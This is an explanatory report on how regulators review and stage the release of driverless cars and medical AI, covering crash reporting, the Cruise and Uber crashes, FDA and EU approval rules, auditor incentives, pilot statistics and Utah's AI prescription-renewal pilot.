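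Federal review therefore depends mostly on what happens after release. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a driverless car's crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opens, or a vehicle needs towing. It must report most less serious crashes monthly. The order also covers crashes that the car may have helped to cause without touching anyone, which Waymo's published comparison leaves out. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

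Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA sees all three, but outside researchers might not. Without the first two, they cannot estimate how often a particular version fails under particular conditions.

The order does not require a report when a taxi enters a closed lane without hitting anything, as Waymo's did in autumn 2026. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents if it learns of them.

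NHTSA now wants to test how automated cars drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency will draw up a list of "behavioral competencies" with tests for each, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know for certain whether a car meets the requirements. The tests could, for example, resemble the Michigan competency test.

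A fixed set of tests would give manufacturers that certainty, but it would be weaker evidence of safety. A driving examiner who sees a learner make three good left turns can reasonably expect the fourth to go well, but experiments by Li and colleagues showed that testers cannot assume this of driving software. Developers could also tune their software to a published list, so NHTSA would learn more if it varied the details of each test and kept some of them secret.

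### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the type of collision, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

For a regulator, the dragging was the most important part of the crash. A human driver might have failed to avoid the first impact too, but most would not have driven on with a person under the car. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. When Cruise staff met California officials the day after the crash, they played a video but did not point the dragging out. The officials later said they had seen only the part up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a bad internet connection may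 have interrupted the video. It also blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to change how the software responds after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Later that year it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business that December.

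California had the power from the first day to stop the fleet, but its officials did not know they had a reason to use it because they relied on the company's account of a recording that only the company held. An audit trail like the one Falco and colleagues propose would help if the regulator automatically received the raw recording after every serious crash.

Cruise's penalties came to $2 million, and General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, since it could no longer carry passengers without a driver in California. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly argues that technology companies often treat fines as a routine expense. Drug companies have a stronger reason to comply because they cannot sell a drug until a regulator approves it.

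### Approval in Europe and under United Nations rules

European countries require approval before a new type of car goes on sale. The manufacturer applies to a national authority, which examines the design and has the car tested. Once one EU country approves a type, the others accept it.

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways. It initially allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023. Xiao and colleagues used the regulation's careful-driver model to judge which crashes were avoidable. A separate EU regulation of 2022 covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless taxis. Under it, the approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety argument and safety management, runs its own tests, and receives reports once the vehicles are in use. The regulation originally limited approval to 1,500 vehicles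 of each type per year.

In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, with a vote due in June. It would require manufacturers to provide a safety case and to monitor their systems after release. UN vehicle regulations take about six months to come into force after adoption, so this one could not apply before 2027.

European reviewers see the safety argument for a self-driving car before the car is released. They have less experience with large driverless fleets than US regulators do, and no approval process could have tested every layout of traffic cones that confused Waymo's taxis.

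### Clearance of medical devices

The FDA reviews most medical AI before sale, usually through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Manufacturers can often do this by comparing accuracy alone, which helps explain why so few cleared devices have had a trial that measured patients' health. New kinds of device and those with the highest risks go through more demanding reviews.

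Software can also reach patients without this review. Hundreds of hospitals installed the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which the FDA had not cleared. The FDA first authorised an AI-based sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024.

After release, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. This requirement works better when a pump breaks than when an alarm fails to sound. If a septic patient dies without an alert, staff may blame the illness, so nobody files a report.

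### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots, fits this system badly. A chatbot accepts any question and may answer the same one differently each time, so testing every possible interaction may be impractical, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on what to do instead. According to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

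The paper ranks devices on two axes. One is how independently the device acts. At the lowest level it gives information, and at the next it directs someone towards an action. Above that, it acts under a clinician's supervision or entirely on its own. The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could do. These examples come from the summary in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026):

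| What the device does | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower a device's level. A device for patients may rank higher than the same device for doctors, because patients are less able to notice a mistake.

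The FDA is considering tests of competence loosely based on how doctors qualify. Doctors pass exams and work under supervision before practising independently, but they are not examined on every case they might meet. A device would similarly start with benchmark tests of the finished product. These would check, among other things, whether it recognises emergencies without sending everyone to hospital, indicates when it is uncertain, and gives consistent answers to reworded questions.

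The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one or more methods. It could run the device on past patients' data, run it on live data with the output hidden from staff, test it with trained actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its answers on real cases, or conduct a prospective study. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence.

Earlier tests suggest that the choice of method matters a great deal. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did better than real users, who often left out information. Trained actors could hide the same problem if they are told to describe every symptom clearly.

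A device also needs a standard to meet. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. The median clinician is the easier standard to meet. But copies of one device, like taxis that share their software, can make the same mistake in every clinic, and comparing error rates does not reveal this.

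The most disputed idea is to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release covers one version of a product at one point in time and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one patient in 5,000. A trial of 2,000 patients has a 67% chance of including no such case. If 100,000 patients then use the chatbot each month, it harms about 20 in the first month. Monitoring after release can therefore reveal a harm that the trial would probably miss, but only after people have suffered it and somebody has connected those 20 cases with the chatbot. Relying on monitoring to find what trials miss makes most sense for harms that are mild, quick to appear and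 easy to trace.

Other responses were more cautious. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that benchmarks and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She also thinks the FDA skipped the earlier step of addressing how a manufacturer should write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Without those requirements, it is unclear what would count as passing. She adds that the FDA has previously offered to accept later data in place of earlier data but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

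In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. Otherwise, two companies could classify similar products differently. The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" and prefers to test whether a device performs specific tasks. That objection is sound, because a high score on a medical exam is weak evidence that a chatbot will ask a patient the right follow-up question.

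### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classes AI in such products as high-risk and adds requirements for training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Notified bodies will be able to demand the training and test data, and also the trained model if they cannot judge the system without it.

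Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission had also proposed leaving medical devices mainly to medical-device law, which would remove many of the direct duties. The Act already leaves cars mainly to vehicle law.

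*Beyond Automation* (2026) explains that hospitals will also have to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse with 30 patients and no power to switch off an alarm would not qualify, even if she saw every alert.

### Hospital committees and assurance laboratories

A hospital can test software on its own patients' records, which a national regulator cannot easily do. A committee of clinicians and data specialists can review the results and refuse to install a model, or switch it off later. In April 2020, the AI committee at the University of Michigan's hospital stopped using Epic's sepsis model because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients so much that the model was raising too many false alarms.

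Not all hospitals test the predictive models they use. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals used such models. Of these, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals also build their own models, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write rules for models that academic hospitals develop and use, separate from the rules for commercial devices.

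Small hospitals rarely have the staff or data to test an AI model well. In December 2023, members of the Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and technology companies, proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to do this for them. The laboratories would test models on data from many kinds of hospital and publish the results. Officials from the Biden administration helped write the proposal.

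Start-ups and Republican members of Congress objected that large hospitals and technology companies would be judging their smaller competitors. The plan lost government support under the Trump administration, whose deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, said in October 2025 that the coalition did not speak for the government. No national network with federal backing has followed. The coalition turned to voluntary guidance, published in September 2025 with the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor. The guidance advises hospitals to test AI locally and keep monitoring it, but small hospitals still have to find someone to do this work.

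### Cost, delay and secrecy

Reporting crashes is cheap. NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year on automated driving and driver assistance from around 110 companies, at a total labour cost of $2.4 million, or about $250 per report (*Supporting Statements Part A*, 2026). Trials before release cost far more, and small companies have to pay for them before they earn anything.

Delaying release can also lead to injuries. If Waymo's estimate for human drivers is right, its taxis avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. At their early 2026 pace of 100 million miles in six months, keeping them off the road for that long would have meant about 310 more injury crashes. But this estimate is possible only because the fleet has already driven so many miles. A regulator deciding about a new company does not know whether its cars will perform like Waymo's or have a fault like the one in Cruise's.

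Companies also fear that review will expose their trade secrets. They could share these secrets only with the reviewer. In its discussion paper, the FDA suggests a confidential file in which the developer of a language model describes the model's training data, known failures and planned updates. A company that builds a medical device on the model could refer to the file without reading it. Developers would submit the file voluntarily, and a lawyer quoted in MedTech Dive expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to tell it about updates.

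Confidential review protects secrets but requires the public to trust the reviewer. Falco and colleagues propose that companies publish anonymised records of accidents and near misses for independent researchers to study. Customers can demand access too, and Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI agents insist on audit rights and the records of any incident. A large hospital chain could get such terms from a supplier more easily than a small clinic could.

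### Who reviews the reviewers

Skilled reviewers are scarce. NHTSA estimates that its staff spend only 15 minutes screening each of three-quarters of the crash reports. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, partly because its own follow-up often began several days later. Consumer Reports wanted the agency to strengthen the programme instead, and criticised it for no longer requiring reports of some crashes involving driver assistance (*Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*), but more reports would help only if NHTSA also had the staff to read them.

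Reviewers may also have the wrong incentives. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* points out that this applies to the people who supervise an AI system and to those who check the supervisors. European manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, and companies in Falco and colleagues' scheme would presumably pay their auditors, so an auditor who fails too many clients may lose them. Falco and colleagues reply that a safety failure would ruin an auditor's reputation, and that professional bodies could withdraw the licences of dishonest auditors. They model the scheme on financial auditing, which mostly works but did not prevent the Enron fraud.

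*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a better remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. A regulator could pay AI auditors in the same way, with money collected from the companies.

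### Evidence that review works

Independent review has found serious faults in both cars and medical AI. The University of Michigan's test showed that Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly. Crash reports led NHTSA to investigate Avride, whose automated cars had been in 16 crashes in Texas with a safety monitor on board. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the investigation opened on 6 May 2026, and on 20 August NHTSA received notice of a recall of 223 vehicles whose software could change lanes without leaving a safe distance. Avride was to update all of them by the end of that month.

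Determining whether the update prevented crashes would require crash rates per mile from before and after it. Avride argued that its rate was already falling. Waymo's first recall for construction zones did not end the problem, so a review that correctly identifies a fault can still lead to a repair that fails.

The best evidence that review reduces harm comes from ordinary workplaces. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (*Science*, 2012) studied safety inspections that California assigned at random among workplaces in dangerous industries. Injuries fell by 9.4% at inspected workplaces compared with similar uninspected ones, and the researchers found no loss of jobs. But a factory inspector can see that a saw is missing its guard and tell the owner exactly how to fix it, whereas an inspector of a neural network usually has to infer the fault from the network's failures, and needs the company's records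 to find those failures.

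## Pilot projects and staged release

A company that cannot prove in advance that its system is safe can limit how many people the system might hurt while the company collects evidence. It starts with a few cars or patients under close supervision and expands only while the record stays good. The company may then discover a serious fault when ten taxis are on the road instead of 3,000.

### What a clean pilot rules out

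Suppose 3,000 patients use a medical chatbot in a pilot and none of them comes to serious harm. By the rule for a run without failures, this gives 95% confidence that the chatbot seriously harms fewer than one patient in 1,000. The true rate could be just below that limit, in which case a release to 300,000 patients would seriously harm about 300.

A clean record of n patients leaves open any rate up to about 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many patients, the expected number of people harmed could be as high as

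(3 ÷ n) × kn = 3k.

The risk at each stage depends on how many times larger it is than the one before, because the size of the pilot cancels out. A next stage twice as large risks about six cases of serious harm, and one ten times as large risks about 30. Expanding in smaller steps takes longer, though, because growing from 3,000 patients to 3 million requires ten doublings but only three tenfold increases.

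Supervision makes a clean record harder to interpret. Suppose a safety driver catches 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes, and a fleet drives a million miles without a crash. That record is consistent with a crash rate of up to about three per million miles with the driver on board, so the same software could crash up to 300 times per million miles without one. The company therefore has to count the mistakes that drivers corrected and work out what the car would have done if they had not intervened.

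### From a safety driver to a public service

A driverless taxi usually goes through four stages:

| Stage | What the company can learn | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver at the wheel | How often a person has to intervene | The driver can brake or steer |
| Empty car | Whether the car copes with nobody at the wheel | Few cars, familiar roads, no passengers |
| Limited public service | How passengers behave, and how often minor crashes happen | A small fleet and area |
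| Wider service | Injury rates and eventually death rates | Regulators can restrict or suspend the fleet |

California builds these stages into its permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for general use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permits from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo received permission to test cars without a safety driver in October 2018, and to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night, in August 2023.

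Draft rules the department published in April 2025 would require at least 50,000 miles at each test stage before a car could move to the next. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so they would drive 50,000 miles without one about 83% of the time. A car with three times that crash rate would still have none 57% of the time. Testing over that distance can expose gross faults, but it provides little evidence about the risk of injury.

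Regulators can also move a company back a stage. A week after the commission let Cruise expand in August 2023, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine. At the department's request, the company halved its fleet to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 similarly removed one kind of road from the permit.

Britain has allowed companies to apply for driverless passenger permits since May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use this route. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Uber and Wayve run the cars under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the service started on 3 September and that Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for one year. If all 15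 cars cover 30,000 miles each, the trial will total 450,000 miles. Human drivers in the US cities where Waymo operates would have about two injury crashes over that distance. The trial can show how often safety drivers intervene, but two expected crashes are too few to show much about whether the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because Uber had refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved its tests to Arizona, which did not require a permit. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe.

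The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited another second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless emergency braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving. In simulations Volvo ran afterwards, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions.

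Uber relied on the safety driver to make up for these weaknesses. But she had a television programme playing on her phone, and looked back at the road only about a second before the crash. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the previous autumn, and it seldom checked recordings of its drivers. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight.

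Watching a machine that rarely needs help is difficult and gets harder as the software improves. At 25 miles per hour, a driver who has to intervene once in 10,000 miles will do so about once every ten working weeks. A company can respond with shorter shifts, a second person or a camera that detects when the driver looks away. These measures need testing too, because during a supervised pilot the driver is part of the safety system.

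Uber's cars had driven roughly three million miles by then. Over that distance, human drivers would have about a 3% chance of causing a death. One crash is far too little data to measure a death rate, but it was a strong warning that the cars were not ready.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Aircraft makers have long accepted that they cannot test a new type for its whole life before selling it. Flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000 flights, whereas Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million by 2014. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certification needs to justify confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

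In a 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues work out how fast a driverless fleet can safely grow, using a method they call confidence bootstrapping. At each decision, the assessor calculates the chance that the fleet will get through a stated amount of further driving without an accident caused by its software.

The assessor needs some confidence c, before any driving, that the software has no fault that could cause an accident. If it does have one, let s be the chance that it would have completed the record so far without an accident. Its chance of completing that record and then driving k times as far again is s multiplied by itself k + 1 times. Given the clean record, the confidence in the next stage is therefore

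[c + (1 − c)sᵏ⁺¹] ÷ [c + (1 − c)s].

Nobody knows s, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest confidence. A fault that caused frequent accidents would probably have caused one already, while an extremely rare one would probably cause none in the next stage either. The worst case lies between them. With c at 92% and k at 5, the worst case is near s = 0.7, which gives a confidence of about 95%. If a fleet has driven a million miles without an accident, we could then be about 95% confident that it would drive five million more without one. Bishop and colleagues call this the confidence horizon.

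The horizon is shorter in calendar time if the fleet is growing, because more cars use up the permitted miles faster. The last column below assumes that a company has been adding cars at a steady rate for one year:

| Further driving, as a multiple of the record | Confidence needed before any driving | Time until the growing fleet reaches the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 82% | 5 months |
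| 5 | 92% | 17 months |
| 10 | 93% | 28 months |
| 100 | 95% | 9 years |

All the rows give 95% confidence of no accident. In the bottom row, the assessor has to be that confident from the start, so the record adds almost no confidence.

Expanding too suddenly can undo much of what a pilot has gained. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. If that record supports five times as much further operation (k = 5), the same five vehicles can run for another ten years. If the company instead adds ten vehicles a month, the supported period falls to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

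The main difficulty is that assessors need substantial confidence at the start that the system has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think this confidence might be justified for a truck in a mine or a driverless metro train, if a simple safety monitor covers every hazard. They do not expect anyone to have it for a car on public roads. For early road tests, they suggest that assessors instead need confidence in a failure rate so low that it hardly matters over the next few months. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident of such a rate and wants 90% confidence of no accident, which gives a k of 3. One car could then drive for a month, followed by three cars for a month and nine for another. Those 13 car-months of driving would support about four more months with nine cars.

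Like the mileage formulas, the method assumes that the software and its operating conditions stay the same. It also discards all the confidence gained so far after a single accident. That is reasonable in the first weeks of a trial but not later, because even an acceptable car will crash eventually. A car that averages one serious accident per 100 million miles has about a 10% chance of having one in its first 10 million.

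### Silent trials in hospitals

A hospital can begin with much less risk than a taxi company, because it can run software on patients' data without affecting their care. It first tests a model, such as the sepsis alarm, on past records. It then runs a silent trial, in which the model receives live data but nobody sees or acts on its output. If the model does well, staff use it under supervision, perhaps in a randomised trial, and then in routine care with continued monitoring.

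Testing a model on past records can make it look better than it is, because a record may include a laboratory result that arrived hours after the model would have had to raise an alarm. A silent trial, which runs the model on current patients without showing clinicians its output, exposes such problems. The results are also easier to judge because the output cannot affect what happens next. Car companies do the same in shadow mode, running new software in a car while a person or an older version of the software drives.

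In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues describe a model they built at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The infants' ages, the image format and the balance between left and right kidneys had all changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial patients. If the hospital had put the model into routine use after testing it only on past records, doctors would have received worthless predictions.

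A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the system's output, because they never see it. Shadow mode has a similar limit. If the new software would have turned left where the car went straight, the recording doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to the turn.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has one of the most advanced pilots of medical AI that acts on its own. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through a service called Doctronic. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as it keeps to a contract with safety conditions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that a patient chooses from a list of about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4.

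Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before a pharmacy receives them, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The software then works alone, with random checks. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage. If the software makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 1,000, doctors have a 71% chance of seeing at least one such mistake if they check all 1,250 cases, but only a 30% chance if they check the first 250 and a tenth of the next 1,000.

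Fierce Healthcare gives these results for the first five months:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests that the software recommended for renewal | 72% |
| Recommended renewals that the first doctor accepted | 91% |
| Recommended renewals that the first or second doctor accepted | 97% |
| Refusals that doctors thought appropriate | 69% |

The 97% figure is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not accepted, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Doctors considered the other 31% of refusals too cautious, which is the safer kind of error at this stage. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more requests, but these figures would not apply to that new version.

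Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic had received 2,317 requests by the end of September, of which the software completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals under review, both doctors disagreed with the software over a safety concern. The company reports no adverse events, but fewer than 600 renewals without harm are too few to rule out serious harm in one case out of 200. For at least the first seven months, doctors also checked every renewal before it went out, so the record does not show what the software would have done alone.

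The software works mainly from patients' answers and a record of which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that this record lacks laboratory results and doctors' notes, which are most useful for the long-term conditions that Doctronic handles. It still recommends that the company encourage but not require patients to share their medical records, partly because the list of drugs already excludes those that need routine blood tests. That exclusion is not complete, because the list includes the diuretic chlorthalidone, for which the memorandum proposes a blood test.

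The office also proposed removing the heart drug flecainide and adding questions about bleeding before the software renews blood thinners. One of the main reasons to run a pilot is that it can be changed when new concerns arise. But these concerns came from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, who knew without a pilot that these drugs are dangerous. The chair of the medical board told the Associated Press that board members had learned of the programme from news reports, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

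There is even less evidence of benefit. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* described only anecdotes, such as help in several languages and at night, because the office had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages. Utah has nevertheless expanded its programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots extend to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Using outside evaluators is an improvement on the first pilot, whose results came from the company's own doctors. Ten volunteer clinicians were still reviewing those results for the state in November.

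### Regulatory sandboxes in Britain and the European Union

Utah's scheme is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets companies try products under supervision and may suspend some of its usual rules. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a different kind, called the AI Airlock. In December 2024 it chose five medical products for the first round, and in 2025 it chose seven for the second. One of the first five, SmartGuideline, uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from national treatment guidelines. The project examined how to detect invented answers.

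Companies and officials use the Airlock to work out what evidence a new kind of product should need, which can improve later reviews. The Airlock does not approve products or exempt them from the law, and taking part is not evidence that a product is safe.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, originally by 2 August 2026. Spain started early and selected 12 high-risk systems in 2025. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but they must still pay for any damage they cause. The authorities can stop a test if they find a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. It is too early to say whether products that have been through a European sandbox cause less harm than others.

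### Updates and monitoring

Staged release takes months or years, and developers will want to improve their models during that time. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new FDA review. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to get certain future changes approved in advance by submitting a document called a predetermined change control plan.

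In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. For the sepsis alarm, it might propose retraining the model on each hospital's records once a year. The new version would have to catch at least as many cases as the old one, with no more false alarms, on patients whose records were not used in training. If it passed, the manufacturer could release it without another review. The plan would not cover releasing a version that failed, or using the alarm on children for the first time.

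Such a plan saves reviewers from examining every routine update, but a weak test could let bad versions through. Suppose an update that brings no improvement has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a manufacturer tries 20 such updates, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test patients each time.

Hospitals also have to watch for changes they did not make, such as a different mix of patients. If a hospital has 100 sepsis cases a month and the alarm normally catches 60 of them, chance alone can move the monthly figure by about ten cases either way. A real fall from 60% to 50% would be hard to recognise in one month, but fairly clear after four. A hospital with 25 cases a month would need 16 months to collect as much evidence.

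Staff can spot some warning signs sooner by counting alerts every day, without waiting to find out who had sepsis, and by checking that laboratory results are still reaching the model. Monitoring reduces harm only if someone has the authority to switch the model off, as the University of Michigan's committee did with Epic's sepsis model, and if the ward can manage without it.

### Objections to pilots

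Herzberg had never agreed to take part in Uber's tests. Passengers in London can refuse a Wayve car and switch to an ordinary one, as Nordqvist reports, but a pedestrian in front of the Wayve car has no such choice. Asking for consent is easier in medical pilots. Utah Department of Commerce (2026) published an agreement that requires Doctronic to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, and how the company will use their data, before the software handles their request.

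Defenders of road trials reply that learner drivers also practise among people who never agreed to it, and that keeping a safer technology off the road harms bystanders too. The comparison with learners is only partly convincing, because a fault in shared software can affect a whole fleet rather than one car, and the company profits from the test. Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, so public authorities have to decide for them, and the people most affected may have little influence. San Francisco's fire department had recorded 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work in 2023 before the California commission voted that August. The city objected to the expansion, but the state had the authority to decide.

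Companies also tend to choose easy places for their pilots. In Phoenix, where Waymo began its driverless service, human drivers have fewer than a third as many injury crashes per mile as in San Francisco. Starting somewhere easy is the right way to limit harm, but the pilot's record then supports less confidence in the system's safety elsewhere. If 3,000 trips without a failure imply a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 in the pilot city, the rate could still be one in 100 in a city where the situations that cause failures are ten times as common.

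Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues transfer evidence from winter to summer with a calculation that depends on the new conditions being no more dangerous than the old ones. A company that moves from an easy city to a hard one usually cannot assume this. It can put safety drivers back in the cars for the first months, or include some difficult districts in the original pilot. Medical pilots have the same problem when patients choose whether to take part. The people who ask an AI to renew their prescriptions may be healthier, or better at describing their symptoms, than those who don't.

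A pilot can also continue after bad results if nobody has decided beforehand what would end it. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. It promised that the company would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second stage and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, but it gave no figure for either.

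A numerical rule for pausing a pilot would be easy to write. Suppose a regulator will accept serious harm to one patient in 10,000, and decides to pause a pilot of 3,000 patients if two are seriously harmed. A system that just meets the standard has less than a 4% chance of triggering the pause, while one that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 has an 80% chance. Officials would still need to use judgement, since a patient might be harmed for reasons unrelated to the software. The rule allows for this because it pauses the pilot without cancelling it, and the regulator can let the company resume once an investigation has found the cause.
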